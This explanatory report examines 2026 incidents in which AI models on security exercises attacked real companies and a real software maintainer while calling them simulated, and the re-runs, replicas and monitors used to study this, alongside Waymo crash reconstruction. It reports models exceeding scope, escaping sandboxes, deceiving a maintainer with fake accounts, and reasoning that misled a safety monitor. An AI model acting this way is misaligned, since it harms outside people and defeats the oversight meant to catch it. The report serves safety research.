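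Most of the models looked elsewhere after failing at the intended task. Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions on its fictional target before it found a real company with nearly the same name. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried eight times to end the exercise, but the command failed because of a fault in the testing software.

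### How the models handled signs of reality

Opus 4.7 recognised that the company's website was real and that the data it was reading belonged to real users. It assumed the company was part of the exercise because the exercise's network could reach it and the names matched. Researchers later paused copies of the transcript and questioned the model. In 89 percent of its answers it said that the company was real, and in 75 percent it said that it had permission to access the system. When they asked who had given that permission, it conceded every time that its actions were not allowed.

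Early in its run, Mythos 5 noted that publishing the software would be wrong if the internet was real, but in the same stretch of reasoning it decided that the internet was simulated. According to Anthropic, it based this on not recognising the organisations that vouched for the websites' identity, which were genuine, and on the computers showing the year 2026. The argument from the date is plainly wrong, because a real computer in 2026 also shows 2026. The current year can look like the future to a model because the text it learns from ends some time before its release. Mythos 5 never seriously returned to the question. When security scanners installed its software, Mythos 5 took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

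The research model tested whether the internet was real. It found genuine security certificates but also received some replies that seemed too fast for a real connection, and concluded that it was inside a replica of the whole internet. It then broke into a real company's system. More than 400 actions later, it recognised the company's name, declared the system out of scope and stopped.

The early Opus 4.6 never called its surroundings simulated. It mostly described the machines it attacked as part of the exercise, and it mentioned that they might belong to somebody else in only about 1 percent of its reasoning passages.

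### Operational failure or biased reasoning

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developers intend. The prompt had said that the models had no internet access, so it was arguably reasonable for them to think that everything they reached was simulated. Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that its most recent model had stopped by itself, but warned against drawing strong conclusions from three cases.

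By the end of August, the diagnosis had changed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, but still described the misleading setup as a contributing cause. The September assessment calls these problems biased reasoning and recklessness. It also withdraws the July claims about what the models believed, because those claims relied on what the models had written about themselves.

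A properly sealed environment would have prevented all four incidents, so nobody disputes the operational failure. People disagree about whether the models would have behaved well with better evidence that the systems were real. If Mythos 5 acted on an honest mistake, clearer evidence should have changed its actions.

### Re-running the transcripts

To test this, Anthropic cut the transcripts off at chosen points, edited what the model had just read, and let the model continue many times. When the model took several more steps, another Claude model wrote the computer's output. A language model then judged what the tested model had done.

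When the researchers added clearer signs of a real internet just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the software, the share of runs in which its written reasoning mentioned that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent. The share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45 percent. At an earlier point, it acted outside the exercise in 74 to 89 percent of runs, whether the researchers added signs of reality, signs of simulation or nothing. These results are the main evidence against the July diagnosis, because the added information changed the model's written reasoning but barely changed its actions.

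Mythos 5 did change its behavior when one added line said that a machine was live on the public internet and not a replica. It never published the software by its original route, although in 22 percent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. This result fits the July diagnosis better, since the model avoided a target once it could not doubt that the target was real. But real systems rarely come with such an explicit statement.

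Reminders of the exercise's limits became less effective as the model kept working. Researchers inserted a message that restricted the model to the systems named in its task. The model stopped in 90 percent of runs when the message came directly before its next step, in 55 percent when one step of its own work came in between, and in 40 percent when three steps did. Anthropic suspects that the model tends to continue whatever it is already doing, and that this tendency also affected how it interpreted new evidence.

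In another test, copies of Mythos 5 were each given a single reply from the original run, without the rest of the transcript, and had to say whether it pointed to a real or a simulated system. They judged 79 percent of the replies to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly described incoming evidence that way after only 1 percent of its actions.

Part of this difference may be reasonable, because the copies did not have the prompt's false statement about internet access. That statement less convincingly explains why the model's answers changed over the run. The model acknowledged possible effects on the real world in up to 88 percent of answers soon after it committed to its plan, but in almost none by the time it published the software, when it had seen far more evidence. It also acknowledged possible harm more often when the question was framed as a private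 note that no operator would read (27 percent of answers, compared with 13 percent).

The research model's decision to stop looks less encouraging after the re-runs, because it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of runs restarted from that point. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in each further ten actions, it would need about 120 actions to have an even chance of stopping. Anthropic points out that the chances may not be independent, in which case some runs might never stop. The model never stopped when the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictional one, and it always stopped when they began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real.

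When the researchers added an instruction that let the research model end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, it stopped within four steps of losing its target in every run. Such an instruction might therefore have prevented this incident, even with the same model and the same open connection.

Opus 4.7 responded more to being denied permission than to evidence that the company was real. It acted against the real company in about 69 percent of unedited re-runs and in 67 percent when researchers added a record showing that the business had existed for years. The rate fell to 23 percent when a notice on the company's system forbade access, and nearly all of the remaining activity was read-only. A firm message from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

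Newer models generally did better on these transcripts. In re-runs from the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Mythos 5 held back about 23 percent of the time, its successor Mythos 5.1 about 85 percent, and Claude Opus 5 every time. But Opus 5 almost never held back in re-runs of the research model's transcript from the point where that model began to attack neighbouring systems. These comparisons are weak evidence of what a model would do from the start, because it continues from another model's actions for only one step.

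The re-runs have other weaknesses. Some of the computer's replies were invented, which may have made the added signs of reality less convincing. The transcripts also already contained harmful steps, so the re-runs don't measure how often a model would begin such an attack. Anthropic trusts the comparisons between conditions more than the individual percentages, because errors by the language model judging the re-runs would probably affect all the conditions similarly.

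### Evidence from inside the model

Anthropic used interpretability tools, which read information from a neural network's internal numbers, to look for doubts that Mythos 5 did not write down. One tool, a natural language autoencoder, turns those numbers into a short text description. Mythos 5's reasoning explicitly mentioned a simulation at 234 actions. At 44 of them (19 percent), the description contained a sign that the system was real, although the accompanying reasoning did not question the simulation.

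A simpler tool compares the internal numbers with the pattern that usually comes before a particular word. Patterns for words such as "perhaps" appeared at 11.6 percent of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated and at 8.2 percent in similar control sentences.

These results are too weak to show that the model knew the truth and hid it. The autoencoder can produce false descriptions, and the simpler tool produces only single words. Some descriptions of the model's later answers referred to building a justification for continuing. They may just describe the text, because the model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic considers the results inconclusive and trusts the model's written reasoning and follow-up answers more.

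The reasoning in the Mythos 5 transcript also misled a monitor that Anthropic uses to find dangerous behaviour after the fact. When Anthropic ran the transcript through the monitor, it flagged only about 1 percent of the actions, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

All these tests come from Anthropic, the company that built the models. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, for an independent investigation with access to transcripts and staff. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the report about Anthropic that METR released on 5 November is separate from the investigation and covers the use of AI in the company's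 own research.

### Real people described as personas

Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) dates a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, to 25–28 July 2026. The Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a capture-the-flag exercise on a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations.

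In the most serious run, Mythos 5 failed with the expected methods and wrongly assumed that an unrelated software project belonged to its target. It submitted harmful code to the project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the run ended when its time ran out. Anthropic called this deception a severe form of dishonesty that it had not seen in its own tests.

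Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, report that the model called the people it targeted "personas", meaning invented characters. Yet according to Infobae, the model described other users in the same conversation as real. When the Institute's researchers questioned the model later, it sometimes cited the 2026 date again as a reason for calling the maintainer simulated. It also took agreement between independent websites about dates as a sign of an elaborate fake, although one would expect the same agreement on the real internet.

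The July explanation does not apply here because the Institute had opened the connection on purpose. Parts of the exercise were simulated, however, so the model still had to work out where the simulation ended, and it judged the network correctly but not the maintainer.

### Deciding under doubt

An agent does not need to be sure that a system is real before it has reason to stop. Suppose that, before looking for clues, it puts the odds of a simulation at 99 to 1. It then notices something that is ten times as likely in a real system as in a simulated one. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of reality by this factor:

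$$\frac{P(\text{real} \mid \text{clue})}{P(\text{simulated} \mid \text{clue})} = \frac{1}{99} \times 10 = \frac{10}{99}$$

The chance that the system is real is now 10 in 109, or about 9 percent. The agent can still correctly say that it is probably in a simulation.

Suppose further that acting brings a benefit of 1 if the system is simulated and does harm of 100 if it is real, while stopping is worth 0. If $p$ is the chance that the system is real, the expected value of acting is

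$$(1 - p) \times 1 - p \times 100$$

At 9 percent the value is about −8.3, so acting is clearly wrong. The value is zero at $p = 1/101$, just under 1 percent, so acting was roughly break-even before the clue appeared. If the harm were only five times the benefit, acting would still be worthwhile at 9 percent. Knowing that "this is probably simulated" is therefore not enough to make the right choice, which also depends on the size of the possible harm.

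When Anthropic questioned it in a re-run, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5 percent. At that probability, acting has an expected value of about −4 with the values above. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered its estimate to 1–2 percent or less, without any new evidence. It also argued that its next step, registering an account, was not yet the harmful one. That is fair, but an agent that reasons this way needs to reconsider before the harmful step. In 56 percent of the cases in which Mythos 5 admitted some chance of harm and had to explain why it was continuing, it fell back on certainty that everything was simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7 percent.

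Besides acting or stopping, an agent can ask an operator whether the system is real. If the operator knows the answer and asking reduces the payoff by 0.1, then asking and acting only on a simulated system has an expected payoff of about 0.8, which is higher than that of acting at once or giving up. In the four incidents, nobody was watching in real time to answer such a question, and the one model that kept trying to end its exercise was unable to.

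An agent this cautious can still be useful in security exercises, even though there is always a small chance that the systems it encounters are real. The harm of 100 applies only to actions that would damage an outsider's system if it were real. Attacking the machine named in the task doesn't carry that risk if the operators have chosen the machine properly, so the agent can still attack it. But if that machine stops responding, the calculation implies that the agent should not attack another company's server instead.

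### Why realistic training weakens the clues

A clue is evidence that a system is real only if it is less common in simulations than in reality. Suppose every real website has a valid security certificate. If 10 percent of simulated websites also have one, a certificate is ten times as likely on a real website as on a simulated one, as in the example. If developers improve their simulators until half of simulated websites have one, a certificate is only twice as likely on a real website, and finding one raises the chance that the website is real from 1 percent to about 2 percent. If all simulated websites have one, a certificate provides no evidence, and the chance stays at 1 percent.

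According to Anthropic, security exercises include realistic details so that the results better reflect what a model can do in real settings. But an agent that has seen many convincing fake details has reason to treat a genuine one as fake too.

Training can also affect how likely an agent thinks it is to be in a simulation before it sees any evidence. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulated, and Anthropic suggests that its models may therefore lean towards assuming a simulation when they are unsure. In about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model took reckless, dishonest or destructive actions and justified them by saying that the website or program was not real. It was right each time, so no real system was damaged and the data contained no case that could have corrected the assumption, as with the delivery robot that never drove route B.

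Anthropic has not shown that this caused the incidents. The behaviour became less common as Mythos 5's training went on, and the company found no single root cause. It does think it was a mistake to leave out training tasks that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, which it did partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy.

If clues are unreliable, an operator can give the agent a rule that does not depend on them. Anthropic now advises its testing partners to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if somebody leaves the connection open by mistake, whereas the statement becomes false and misleads the model about everything it finds there. Anthropic also asks its partners to run a separate monitor that has the same list of permitted systems and ends the exercise if the model goes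 beyond it. The re-runs, published in September, support this precaution because they showed how quickly Mythos 5 could override a reminder.

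## Modelling a real incident again in simulation

A real incident happens only once, and its causes are hard to separate. Engineers who rebuild it in a simulator can change one fact at a time, put a different agent in the same position, or test whether a fix would have prevented the harm. Road-safety researchers do this with car crashes, and in 2026 Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute did it with incidents in which language models attacked real systems.

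### Fatal crashes with one driver replaced

Fatal crashes are too rare for a company to study them by driving. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) cites estimates that it would take over 10 billion miles in the United States to show that automated cars prevent fatal crashes. Waymo, the self-driving car company where the team worked, drove 6.1 million miles in 2019. The team instead collected records of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An engineering firm that did not know the purpose of the work reconstructed the vehicles' paths and speeds from police reports, photographs and other evidence.

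The team could use 72 of the crashes. In each simulation they kept the road, the traffic lights and the other party's path, and replaced one driver with Waymo's software. Some crashes had two drivers they could replace, so they ran 91 simulations.

Simply replacing the driver with the software would often have removed the crash only because the car reached the junction later. For example, a speeding driver travelling at 25 metres per second covers the last 200 metres to a junction in 8 seconds. Software that keeps to a limit of 20 metres per second takes 10 seconds, and a crossing car may have gone by then. The team therefore adjusted the timing so that the two vehicles would still collide if neither reacted.

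When the driving software replaced the driver whose unexpected move had started the crash, it avoided a collision in all 52 simulations. This mainly shows that it stops at red lights, gives way and stays in its lane. When it replaced the driver who had to react, it avoided 32 of 39 collisions and made 4 less severe. The other 3, in which another vehicle hit the car from behind, were unchanged. The software's behaviour varies between runs, so the team ran each case five times and reported the worst result.

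Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) summarised this as avoiding or mitigating every crash except those in which another vehicle hit the car from behind. However, the degree of mitigation varied widely. The estimated risk of serious injury fell from 11 to 0.7 percent in one of the four mitigated collisions, but only from 48 to 37 percent in another.

These results compare the software with people who did not avoid a fatal crash, which is a low standard. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) used a tougher standard, comparing the software with a modelled human driver who is sober and always watching the road. In 16 conflicts, the software prevented 12 collisions and the modelled driver prevented 10. The difference is small, but no real driver is always attentive. The 16 conflicts are probably from the earlier study, in which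 the software also needed emergency manoeuvres to avoid 12 collisions and made another 4 less severe. If so, the newer paper adds a better comparison but no new crashes.

Waymo also uses simulated conflicts to check changes to its software. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a set of more than 13,000 scenarios. One release braked earlier than the previous one and had more simulated collisions. But when compared with a modelled human driver, the two releases differed by one collision, because the earlier braking also changed when that driver began to react. The release met Waymo's criteria, and the company made no further changes. A standard that shifts with the software can hide worse performance, so the raw number of collisions is worth reporting too.

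### Assumptions about other road users

In the 2021 crash simulations, the other driver never reacts, even if the real one braked. Scanlon and colleagues call this assumption generally conservative, because drivers often try to avoid an imminent crash. But it can also make a crash easier to avoid, for example if the real driver would have swerved into the path the software chose.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes a two-step method for cases where a safety driver took control of an automated car. Waymo first simulates what the car would have done without the intervention, while other road users follow their recorded paths (log replay). If the simulated car overlaps with one of them, Waymo simulates that road user's reaction where necessary. The second step avoids the false rear-end collisions that log replay can produce because recorded road users don't react to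 the simulated car.

The outcome then depends on the assumed reaction. Suppose two cars travel 20 metres apart at 15 metres per second, and both brake equally hard. If the driver behind starts braking 1 second after the car in front, the rear car stops 5 metres short of the front car. If the delay is 1.5 seconds, the cars collide.

Newer work tries to make these reactions more realistic. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents CrashSim, a generator of crashes in which road users form an intention, notice the danger, react and then collide. In real crashes, vehicles brake harder as the collision approaches. CrashSim reproduces this, while in two other generators vehicles mostly accelerate towards the automated car. Software that does badly against those two generators may be failing in situations that few real drivers would create. Even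 a generator that matches the overall pattern cannot show what one particular driver would have done.

### Anthropic's replicas

The re-runs in the previous section continued from the middle of real transcripts. Anthropic also built exercises that start from the beginning, in which another language model, called the auditor, simulates the environment. In the main exercise, the model being tested has to find a flag that it can reach only by going outside the permitted systems.

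In 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 31 percent for Opus 5. These actions included faking an identity, planting harmful software, deceiving a person and breaking into an outsider's system. Newer models were not always better. The older Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company in one of the incidents, had the lowest rate of the four, at 22 percent.

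Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76 percent of its harmful runs. In the rest, it treated the computers as real but described the people as bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only after stating that the environment was simulated. They concluded this less often than Mythos 5 and, when they did, were less likely to do severe harm.

Anthropic warns that the rates are probably too high, because the auditor tries to provoke misconduct. Anthropic also doesn't know how often models face impossible tasks or unclear permissions in normal use.

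A second set of exercises gave models ordinary programming tasks that they could not finish without testing or breaking the limits of their sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59 percent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 percent and Mythos 5.1 in none. The older Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, at 70 percent. These results show that the behaviour predates the newer models and also occurs outside hacking exercises.

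The third replica was a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. None of Anthropic's released models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks did so in 38 percent of runs. This suggests that such training can lead to attacks of this kind, but it does not show what caused the original one, which involved another company's models.

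Anthropic used the transcripts of the real incidents to test one possible fix, a program that its coding product Claude Code can use to check each proposed action and block dangerous ones. The program would have blocked 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 percent of the internal research model's. A fixed transcript cannot show what a model does after a block, so Anthropic continued a few runs from that point. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again.

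### What models do and what they say

Järviniemi and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute used a different method to study the incident in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software maintainer. When the record of a long task becomes too large for a model to process, the software replaces it with a summary and the model continues from there. The researchers made such a summary when Mythos 5 was about to submit harmful code, then changed it and let the model continue.

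The researchers first replaced misleading words, such as "personas" for the people under attack. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the internet connection was live and that the maintainer was not an authorised target. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. Another language model, which had no internet access, simulated the replies to the model's commands, using the original transcript where possible. Separately, the researchers gave models the same summaries and asked them directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

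With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and outside the exercise, but it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. These three runs do not show that Mythos 5 would ignore an operator because, as Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge, an operator would normally put such an order in the instructions and not in a summary.

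Five other models (Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) also often continued the attack in situations where they answered that it would harm real people. Opus 5.5 never continued it. The gap between answers and actions depends partly on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

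A model can answer correctly and still attack if it never considers the question while working. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

Mythos 5's answers also changed during the attack. The researchers interrupted 25 runs after every step to ask about the maintainer, and the model increasingly said that the maintainer was simulated. The new information did not justify this change. Another language model judged that the information counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, for a link in one, and neither way in six. Mythos 5 often relied on bad arguments, for instance that a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant meant that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files.

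### A hundred new scenarios

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models on 100 simulated security exercises to find out whether the incident was a one-off. Each exercise began with a summary of failed attempts at the task. The researchers measured how often a model then tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider, such as the maintainer of a public software project.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given in other runs for not attacking |
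|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never attempted a delivery, mostly because it expected the attack to be difficult, so a more capable model with the same attitude might go ahead. The low rate for Opus 4.8 may be an underestimate, because 153 of its 200 runs reached the limit on text length before the exercise was over.

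Opus 5 has a rate of 1 percent in the table and 31 percent in Anthropic's replica, partly because Anthropic counted a fake identity as severe harm, while the table counts only attempts to deliver harmful code. Opus 4.8, for example, created a fake identity in 27 percent of the Institute's runs but attempted a delivery in only 8 percent. The auditor's behaviour and the scenarios also differed, so each rate depends on the test setup as well as the model.

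Starting conditions also matter. Mythos 5.1 often continued the attack in the replica of the maintainer incident, which began with the attack already under way, but it attempted a delivery in only one of 300 runs of the new exercises. A model may be more willing to continue an attack than to start one.

### When the agent is right about the simulation

Driving software has no reason to drive differently because a crash is simulated, but a language model may behave differently if it works out that its target is not real. In a replica of an incident, that conclusion is correct, so a model that takes a harmful action there may not take the same action against a real system.

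In 89 percent of its runs on the 100 exercises, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that the replies to its commands were fabricated, compared with 24 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10 percent for every other model. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore left Astra out of their main analysis of the maintainer incident. They kept it in the 100 exercises but warned that it might behave differently in a real exercise with real internet access.

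They still recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. In the real incidents, models also said that real targets were simulated, often for bad reasons. OpenAI has reported such statements in 0.76 percent of its internal use of models, outside any test. Astra's attacks also went beyond its instructions, whether or not the target existed.

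This is a good argument against dismissing the misconduct, but the measured rates still don't predict how often it would happen on real systems. Suppose an agent calls its surroundings simulated in a share $q$ of runs, and does harm in a share $h$ of those runs and in no others. Its overall rate of harm is $qh$. If $q$ is 50 percent in the replica and $h$ is 60 percent, the rate is 30 percent. On real systems, with the same $h$, the rate would be 0.6 percent if the agent mistook them for a simulation in 1 percent of runs, and 24 percent if it did so in 40 percent. The replica helps to estimate $h$, but $q$ has to be measured in real use.

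Even $h$ may differ, because an agent may act more boldly when it has good evidence that it is in a simulation. OpenAI's figure of 0.76 percent for $q$ comes from everyday work and may be far too low for an impossible hacking task. Anthropic reports that during Mythos 5's real incident, the model described what it received as part of a simulation after 72 percent of its actions, though that is a single run.

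The Institute's argument is therefore strongest for models like Mythos 5, which rarely called the replies fabricated and has attacked real targets, and weaker for Astra.

A model can also look safer than it is if it behaves well because it suspects researchers are testing its conduct. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2 percent of runs. Newer Anthropic models raised it much more often and attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at recognising tests.

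The Institute is working on more realistic simulations, which should make the measurements easier to interpret. But if developers also train models in these simulations, doing so may weaken the clues that a model could use to recognise a real system, as the previous section explained.

### Incidents as tests and training material

Anthropic has made its three replicas a standard part of testing before release. Waymo considers adding every collision it observes to its library of scenarios. In the 2021 crash study, Scanlon and colleagues warn that engineers could fit the software's design to the study's few crashes if they judged it by those alone. A language model that passes a replica of one incident may likewise have learned to handle only that incident.

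Researchers can reduce this risk by keeping the conflict and changing the details. In August 2026, a user asked an AI agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class, and the agent cancelled another member's booking. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) cites this case as motivation for a simulated office in which agents assign work for their users. Some agents learn privately that their user refuses to work with a certain colleague, and have to explain their choices without revealing this. Of 135 agents that tried to keep their user away from the colleague, 107 gave false or misleading reasons, although nobody had told them to deceive.

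Incidents also shape training. Anthropic now makes more use of impossible tasks that reward a model for accepting failure, which it left out of Mythos 5's training. To measure their effect, it copied Mythos 5 partway through training and trained the copy on a broader set of these tasks. A language model then scored each version's reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios, from 1 (unbiased) to 10 (badly biased). The average was 5.2 when the copy was made, 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the copy after the extra training.

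This is direct evidence that the training changes behaviour in simulated tests. The score doesn't show how much of the change is caution, because the extra tasks could also have taught the copy to recognise a test.

The improvement in Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 is little evidence about the effect of training on incidents, since Anthropic was not closely tracking biased reasoning until it analysed the incidents, and it attributes the improvement to other changes in training. The models are therefore less likely to have simply learned these particular tests, but a general habit of suspecting tests could produce the same scores. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also did less harm even when they said their surroundings were simulated. This is some evidence of caution, though a model that believes its target is fake can also believe that somebody is judging its conduct.

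To separate caution from test recognition, researchers could train two copies of a model, only one of them on replicas of incidents, and compare them on unfamiliar tasks that neither copy identifies as a test. Such tasks are becoming harder to build as models get better at recognising tests. Anthropic has published the full Mythos 5 transcript so that others can study it. If later models are trained on it, they may recognise a replica of that incident from its details.
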